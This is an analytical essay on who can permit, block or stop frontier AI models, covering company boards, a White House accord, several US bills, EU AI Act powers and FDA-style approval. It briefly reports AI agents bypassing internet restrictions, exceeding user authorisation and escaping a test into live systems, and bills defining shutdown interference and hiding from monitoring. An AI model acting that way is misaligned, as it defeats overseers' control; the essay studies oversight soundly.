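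Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise its secrecy. They note that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override its decisions. The override matters most because, if investors can set aside the trustees' choice of directors during a dispute, the Trust's majority is secure only while investors and trustees agree. Outsiders cannot tell how easily investors could do this.

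OpenAI relies on a non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Under a restructuring completed in October 2025, the Foundation appoints the directors of the company that runs the business and can remove them. The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, on which Altman sat until 2024. That year, Peters reported in The Verge that OpenAI was making the committee independent, with authority to delay model launches over safety concerns. The committee's power is more direct than the Trust's, since it can delay a single model without replacing anyone. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when the restructuring took effect, so the people who would have to block a profitable release were also responsible for the company's commercial success.

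Yoshino and Lemos suggest a different model, the Oversight Board that Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about posts on its social networks. They are members of the board, and so have an interest in its reputation. The board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether Meta must restore a post or take it down. It has also made more than 300 non-binding recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. From this experience, Yoshino and Lemos argue that an oversight body for AI needs funding the company cannot withdraw and members it can remove only for cause. They also want the body to publish its reasons and the company to respond in public.

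These protections would improve on much of what Anthropic and OpenAI have now. It is less clear whether a company would let such a body make binding decisions about releases. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a frontier model for three months could cost a developer billions of dollars in sales and erase its lead over competitors. Yet even Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company only on individual posts, and on broader matters it can only make recommendations. An AI company might likewise accept binding rulings on small matters but only advice on the release itself.

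### The White House Accord

The American government tried to make some of these arrangements standard in 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control, according to the National Law Review. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they could hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor should also check the controls, although the accord does not specify who would qualify. Fourth, an independent board committee should oversee the auditors' reports and ensure that the company deals with what they reveal.

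Banks and listed companies have used this arrangement for decades. Its main advantage is that bad news can reach the directors without passing through the managers who want to launch. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group sends its advice to the chief executive, who appointed its members. Under the accord, an auditor's report should go to the board committee.

But the accord is voluntary. It carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and the companies need not publish the audits. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A committee could read that a model regularly exceeds its permissions, ask management for a plan and let the release go ahead without breaching the accord. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

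Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One working group deals with the accord, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems.

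The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting. If a company ignored the warning, the government would have to rely on its existing powers or on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the administration. That wish may be strong, because the government can restrict a company's models, as it did with Fable 5.

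On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, according to CNA, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls into effect. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the standards are due. This could be useful if the auditors help show where the standards need to be strict, but a company could also choose its auditor first and then write standards it expects to pass.

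### Whether internal authority binds

The best evidence that companies will restrain themselves comes from OpenAI in 2026. In late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, the company paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This went further than its training pauses in August. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

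OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is stronger evidence than the August and September pauses, which followed incidents. Here the company gave up a planned product because of a test result, which is how a safety framework should work.

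These decisions were expensive, and they count against the view that competition always prevails. But they show only that OpenAI's leadership was willing to stop. Evidence that the company's internal checks bind its leadership would require a case in which the chief executive wanted to release a model and the advisory group or the board prevented it. OpenAI presented the pauses as its own decisions, and its leaders had other reasons for caution, including public alarm about the Hugging Face break-in and preparations to sell shares to the public. The framework would allow future leaders under different pressures to choose differently.

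On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board had the legal power to do so, but it gave employees and investors little explanation. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Less than a week after the dismissal, the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

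A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted within its discretion and because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. Although the dispute was not about whether to release a model, directors who blocked a major release would depend on the same employees and investors. An AI company is worth little if its researchers leave, and many of them own shares whose value depends on new products. The directors might do better if they could show staff a failed safety test. Anthropic's practice of giving the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees could help, because some of the people whose support the board needed would already have seen the evidence.

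A company can also drop a restraint it set for itself, as Anthropic did. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid.

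The argument is partly right, because a pause by one company might delay the most dangerous systems by only a few months if its competitors are close behind. But it depends on the pause not influencing competitors or governments, and a leading company that stopped work and published its reasons might well influence both. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will ever pause.

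The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic removed its promise as its models were approaching a point where keeping it might have become costly. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision took effect, the company had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Such uncertain measurements are also a fair reason to doubt fixed triggers, so the timing does not prove that commercial pressure drove the change.

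Anthropic replaced the promise with narrower ones that apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their level of protection.

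Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause in that case, and it says it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not committed to it. The board and the Trust could still refuse to approve a Risk Report that relied heavily on the competitor's conduct. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers and determined whose safety arguments were adequate.

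## Public authority to permit, block or stop a system

A developer and a government can reasonably reach opposite decisions about a release from the same test results, because they could gain and lose different amounts. Suppose a decision-maker gains B if a released model is safe and loses L if it is unsafe. If p is the chance that the model is unsafe, the expected benefit of release is (1 − p)B and the expected loss is pL. Release is worthwhile when the expected benefit is larger, which happens when p is below B/(B + L).

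To illustrate with invented figures, releasing a model might bring a benefit of $2 billion if it is safe and a loss of $98 billion if it is unsafe. Society as a whole can expect to gain from release only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 2%. A developer that collects the whole benefit but bears only $10 billion of the loss, perhaps because it owns no more than that, can expect to gain at any chance below about 17%. If tests suggest a 5% chance, the developer can expect to make $1.4 billion from release, while society can expect to lose $3 billion.

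Officials can err in the other direction. An official who would get credit for a tenth of the benefit but blame for the entire loss would refuse any model with more than about a 0.2% chance of being unsafe. Refusing a model with a 1% chance would cost society $1 billion on average. Moving the decision from a company to a government may replace one bias with another, unless the law makes the official weigh the benefits too.

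Nobody knows p precisely, so the decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence puts p between 1% and 5%. If the developer must prove that p is below 2%, it will fail and the model will be blocked. If the government must prove that p is above 2%, it will also fail, and the model will be allowed.

### Four kinds of power

When approval is required before release, a developer must apply to an agency to release a particular model and prove that it is safe enough. The developer cannot release the model until the agency approves it. The American Food and Drug Administration controls new medicines in this way. A developer can challenge a refusal in court, but a judge who finds a mistake will usually send the application back to the agency, so the developer still cannot release the model.

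A renewable licence or charter applies to the company, which cannot operate without one. An agency or a legislature grants it and reconsiders it when it expires, and the company has the burden of proof both times. Between renewals, an authority that wants to revoke the licence usually has to prove a breach at a hearing, and the company can then appeal to a court. A licence can cover everything the company does, including its internal use of models. But revoking one is so drastic that an authority may hesitate.

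When an official has the power to issue stop orders, a system keeps running unless the official notices a danger or an incident and orders the company to stop it. The official needs evidence to justify the order. The company normally has to obey first and appeal afterwards.

A government may instead have to ask a court to stop a system. The trigger can be the same as for a stop order, but a judge decides, and the system keeps running until the judge has heard the government's evidence. Either side can appeal to a higher court. Going to court usually takes longer than issuing a direct order, although judges can issue temporary orders within days or hours in an emergency.

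### The European Commission

The European Union already has some power to stop AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale, if its training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

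The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. They can request access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can also issue an alert about a particular model.

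The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not set this condition for requesting a withdrawal, which need only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission therefore has considerable discretion over its strongest measure, and the EU's courts may eventually have to set the limits. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in those courts, but this does not automatically suspend them.

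This procedure suits a methodical investigation better than an emergency. Demanding documents, evaluating a model and discussing remedies with its developer could take months, and the model can stay on the market throughout. A withdrawal would also apply only in the EU. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and could raise the threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power could escape the law.

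The duties increase with the developer's size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance; normally send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
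| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether the safeguards are adequate |

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, which the company could do even if the framework were weak. A verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. Both reports become public with redactions. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over deaths or serious injuries that its wilful misconduct caused.

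Safeguards are adequate under the FRONTIER Act if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test resembles the release threshold B/(B + L), but the bill gives no method for estimating these quantities. In the earlier example, a verifier who valued the benefits at $4 billion instead of $2 billion would accept a 3.9% chance that the model was unsafe instead of 2%. The developer would supply much of the information about future benefits, and it has an interest in a high estimate.

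A poor assessment would not stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill penalises a developer that fails to reply or misleads the government, but leaves the question of when corrective action becomes compulsory to later regulations.

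The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so harm spread across thousands of small incidents would not count. Only certain kinds of incident would count, such as those involving a weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.

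The Secretary could start with a provisional order. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would last at most 45 days. Within 10 days of receiving it, the developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The hearing and decision would have to follow within 30 days.

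To keep the model stopped, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts. Once the final order was issued, the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Until then, a court could hear only a constitutional challenge. A mistaken provisional order could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. If the model earned $100 million a day, the developer would lose $4.5 billion in sales.

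A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That might not deter a developer earning ten times as much from the model, but anyone who wilfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to describe any concern about such a risk from Fable 5 in writing. But the limit applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial ground for the action. Officials who cited a lesser danger or a different purpose could still try to use export controls.

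### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. These companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and maintain the technical ability to stop the system.

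Under the bill, an incident includes unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring, and loss of control. Loss of control is a very broad category that includes a system pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend, so some ordinary malfunctions might qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

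A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

The sponsors cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, yet their bill might not apply to a repeat of it. The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a cybersecurity test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers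 systems that companies offer to others, while the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents left the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's live systems are not a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the outcome would be uncertain.

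Some exclusion is reasonable because developers provoke models into dangerous behaviour to find out what the models can do, and would have less reason to look hard if every discovery could lead to a shutdown. If the exclusion ended when a system affected anyone outside the test, developers would keep most of this protection and the rules would still cover the break-in.

### Anthropic's draft bill

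Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only by court order. The Commerce Department would have to request the order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

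The government would need to show a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly and report any imminent risk of these kinds within 72 hours.

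The harm threshold in Anthropic's draft is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act, but a model would stay online until a judge agreed to stop it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could be offline for weeks before a judge reviewed the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, officials in the Fable 5 case would have had to present their concern in court. Anthropic says they supported that concern only with verbal evidence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this protection because it had to switch off two models in June.

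Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused harm on this scale. Because the test concerns future risk, the government could act before such an incident, but it would have to persuade a judge that an unprecedented event was close. If judges demanded proof that usually exists only after an accident, the power would be of little use.

### The National AI Charter Act framework

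*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) describes a much more demanding system, in which every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would need reapproval every 10 years.

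The framework would also require a developer to show that a high-risk system is safe in an isolated government testing facility before the government allowed it onto the market. Federal inspectors could later trigger an emergency shutdown. Executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every three months under penalty of perjury, and the company could lose its charter for serious misconduct.

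Jayapal bases the proposal on the regulation of national banks, but a specialist agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, charters those banks. Giving the decision to Congress would make it more democratic but also more political. Companies would lobby the legislators deciding their future, and a company could lose its right to operate because Congress was deadlocked. Developers release new AI models every few months, so the 10-year renewal would do little to control individual models, and approval of each high-risk system would matter more.

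The charter conditions extend well beyond safety. For example, a company could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and its board would need a union representative. Jayapal argues that concentrated markets and the pursuit of profit cause many of the harms, so Congress should address them together. But this breadth would give more industries and legislators a reason to oppose the plan. The framework does not yet define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

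### How the designs compare

| | European Commission | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Charter framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of power | Stop power, which fines enforce | Stop order | Stop order | Request to a court | Charter and approval before release |
| Trigger | Breach of duties or systemic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident outside testing | Near-term risk above the harm threshold | Entering the market, renewal, or release of a high-risk system |
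| Who decides | The Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Congress or a new authority for charters; federal government for releases |
| Default | System proceeds | System proceeds | System proceeds | System proceeds | Company or system waits |
| Burden of proof | Commission | Secretary | Secretary | Commerce Department | Company |
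| Appeal | EU courts | Department hearing, then federal courts | Secretary, then federal appeals court | Higher federal court | Depends on bill text not yet written |
| Status, early December 2026 | In force since 2 August | House bill, not law | House bill, not law | Private draft | Framework, not a bill |

Other members of Congress want to prohibit some systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, according to another law firm's overview, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up a safety agency. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research. If that criterion alone were enough, the ban could cover models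 that companies already use.

Several milder proposals would give the government information but no new power to stop a model. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up federal testing and verification under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report incidents promptly. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would support voluntary reporting of flaws.

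### A floor or a ceiling for the states

The FRONTIER Act would also limit state authority by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of the laws the Act targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI and protect children. Their attorneys general could request developers' reports and sue for penalties.

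The ban would cover any state rule that, because of catastrophic risk, requires developers to get approval before releasing a system. The bill creates no federal approval requirement either, so neither the states nor the federal government could require such approval unless Congress later changed the law.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on fewer subjects, but with no end date.

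Supporters of a single standard worry about having to follow 50 sets of rules. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin argues that such a patchwork would make the United States fall behind China. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* bases its case on safety, arguing that protection should not depend on where someone lives, because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50.

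Critics of the June draft did not trust Congress to provide that protection. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told MeriTalk that state lawmakers had acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected similarly. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

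A ceiling prevents states from going further than federal law, while a floor lets them add stricter rules. Trahan now favours a floor. On 19 November she outlined a version of the bill that would override only weaker state laws, but had not published its text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, also with a floor.

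The case for a federal ceiling on state rules is strongest where those rules could conflict. If one state ordered a developer to withdraw a model that another state's hospitals relied on, the developer might struggle to satisfy both states. Reporting duties rarely conflict. A developer can send California a longer report without changing what it sends to New York, and only a few companies would have to. Setting a federal floor for reporting, while giving only the federal government the power to stop a model, would keep most of the benefits of uniformity. The strictest state would then in practice set the reporting standard for the whole country, but the extra cost to these large companies should be modest.

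Time is short for both House bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Lieu also wants his bill to pass before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still be short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. A law will therefore probably need substantial Republican support, which makes Obernolte's position on the floor important.

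### Objections to public authority

Approval before release delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. If the $2 billion benefit in the earlier example arrives evenly over a year, a three-month review costs $500 million. An unsafe release could cause a loss of $98 billion, so the review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one by more than about half a percentage point. A careful technical examination might do that, but a paperwork check probably would not.

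A legislature could limit the burden by requiring approval only for the most capable models and giving the agency a deadline. It would then have to decide whether developers may proceed if the agency misses the deadline. If they may, an understaffed agency will approve models by default, but if they must wait, the deadline does little to help them.

Stop orders avoid this delay but can disrupt everyone who depends on a model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that would lose access. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses it by having the Secretary consider graduated measures when writing the rules, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. These measures would be useful if the danger came from a particular feature, but moving users to an earlier version would not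 help if that version had the same flaw.

A more fundamental worry is how much power these laws would give one official. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary who provides the technical advice, may ignore that advice, and can choose the officer who hears the developer's appeal. The bill limits this power by setting expiry dates, requiring written reasons and requiring notice to Congress within three days. But a president who wanted to punish a company could do considerable damage in the 45 days before a court could review the evidence.

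The opposite abuse is to spare a company that has friends in government. The Commerce Department, which would decide whether to stop a frontier model, faces this suspicion over its handling of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the department says it followed proper procedure in a smuggling case involving one of Nvidia's customers.

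Courts offer little protection against this kind of favouritism, because the FRONTIER Act provides for review of orders but not of failures to issue them. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would have no deadline to respond and no duty to explain a refusal. Requiring a written answer to each referral within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would make inaction harder to hide. Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness, because a judge can rule only if the Commerce Department brings a case.

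Officials may also know too little to use their powers well, because the developer has the model, the test results and most of the experts. To address this, the European Commission has the right to evaluate models, and the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to unredacted records and staff. The US government also has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it over three years. That total is 3% of the minimum that a "very large" developer spends on AI over the same period.

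Requiring approval before release would reduce the government's disadvantage, because the developer would have to supply convincing evidence or keep the model off the market. With a stop order, gaps in the evidence favour the developer. But even an agency that can refuse a release needs people who can tell a sound safety argument from a weak one.

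## Producing evidence before a system is released

When an agency can refuse a product, the company that wants to sell it has a reason to run tests it would otherwise skip. American drug regulation is the best-known example. In 1930 a company could sell a new medicine without testing it, but by the mid-1960s it had to complete a long series of experiments first.

### How drug approval came to require evidence

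Before 1938 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against a medicine only once it was on sale, and mainly if it was impure or its label was false. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture for toxicity. The mixture killed about 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

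Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a drug could reach the market because an overworked reviewer hadn't got to it in time.

The thalidomide case showed how much depended on the reviewer. In 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. While she waited, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell had meanwhile given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical investigation, and the 1938 law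 did little to prevent this.

After the Drug Amendments of 1962, a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug before selling it. The amendments also required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" showing that the drug worked, and gave the FDA more control over experiments on people.

After laboratory and animal studies, companies now usually test a drug on people in three phases, exposing more people only as the evidence grows. They must send the FDA their plans before the first human trial, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. In phase 1, they typically give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to identify side effects and find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients, which provides an early indication of whether it works. In phase 3, they usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several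 hundred to 3,000 patients.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that the FDA's influence comes from its reputation as well as its legal power to reject drugs. Companies design trials around what they expect reviewers to accept, and may abandon a doubtful drug before applying. The agency also helped define what scientists regard as a proper trial. On this account, copying the FDA's statute would not immediately give an AI agency the same influence, because developers would first have to believe that the agency understood their evidence and was willing to turn them down.

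### What a test is worth

The invented figures used earlier for the release threshold can also show how a power to refuse release changes a developer's incentives. A model with a 5% chance of being unsafe would produce a benefit of $2 billion if safe and a loss of $98 billion if not, so society should not allow its release without a test.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, and a test catches 90% of unsafe models and passes 90% of safe ones. The test passes 855 safe models and 5 unsafe ones, so a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being unsafe. Releasing the models that pass brings benefits of $1,710 billion and losses of $490 billion, a net gain of $1.22 billion per model tested.

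The developer in the example bears only $10 billion of the loss. It can expect to make $1.4 billion if it releases the model without a test and $1.66 billion if it tests the model and releases it only after a pass, so the test is worth just $0.26 billion to the developer.

| Illustrative figures, per model | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | −$3.00 billion | +$1.40 billion |
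| Release only after a pass | +$1.22 billion | +$1.66 billion |
| Value of the test if the developer may release without it | $1.22 billion | $0.26 billion |
| Value of the test if an agency would otherwise refuse release | $1.22 billion | $1.66 billion |

If the test costs $500 million, society would want it but the developer would skip it. If an agency refuses to approve untested models, the developer earns nothing without the test, so it would pay for it. This works only if the developer believes the agency will refuse. A developer that expected the agency to approve nine out of ten untested models could expect $1.26 billion without testing. The test would then add only $400 million, less than it costs, so the developer would again skip it.

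The quality of the test matters as much as the power to refuse release. If the test still passed 90% of safe models but caught fewer than about 65% of unsafe ones, the expected losses from releasing the models that passed would exceed the benefits, and society would do better to refuse every model.

A developer can also weaken a good test by choosing which results to submit. If it ran the test five times and reported only the best result, an unsafe model would have a 41% chance of passing, assuming errors are independent across runs. Society would then lose about $0.1 billion per model by relying on a pass. An agency can prevent this by agreeing on the test procedure in advance and requiring the developer to submit every result.

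### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop draw on interviews with 20 experts to examine how FDA-style oversight could apply to general-purpose models. They mainly use the FDA's process for Class III medical devices, its highest-risk category, rather than its process for drugs. Makers of these devices must pass "approval gates" before testing a product on people and again before selling it. The FDA agrees on the testing protocol with the company, can inspect the company's data, and demands more evidence for riskier or more novel products.

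Stein and Dunlop recommend that developers notify regulators of large training runs and document their models and data. A model would then need approval, including a third-party audit, before it reached the market. Regulators would require a second approval for critical or high-risk applications, so a hospital product built on an approved model might still need its own. After release, regulators could demand further evidence, and developers would have to restrict or retire a model that proved harmful.

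*Certified Safe* (2024) also argues for approval regulation of frontier AI, but recommends preparatory work before an agency applies it. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering an order requiring advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to drug review. The White House soon appeared to retreat, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-approval for AI models would slow innovation without improving safety* (2026). Trump's June order on voluntary evaluation disclaims any licensing regime.

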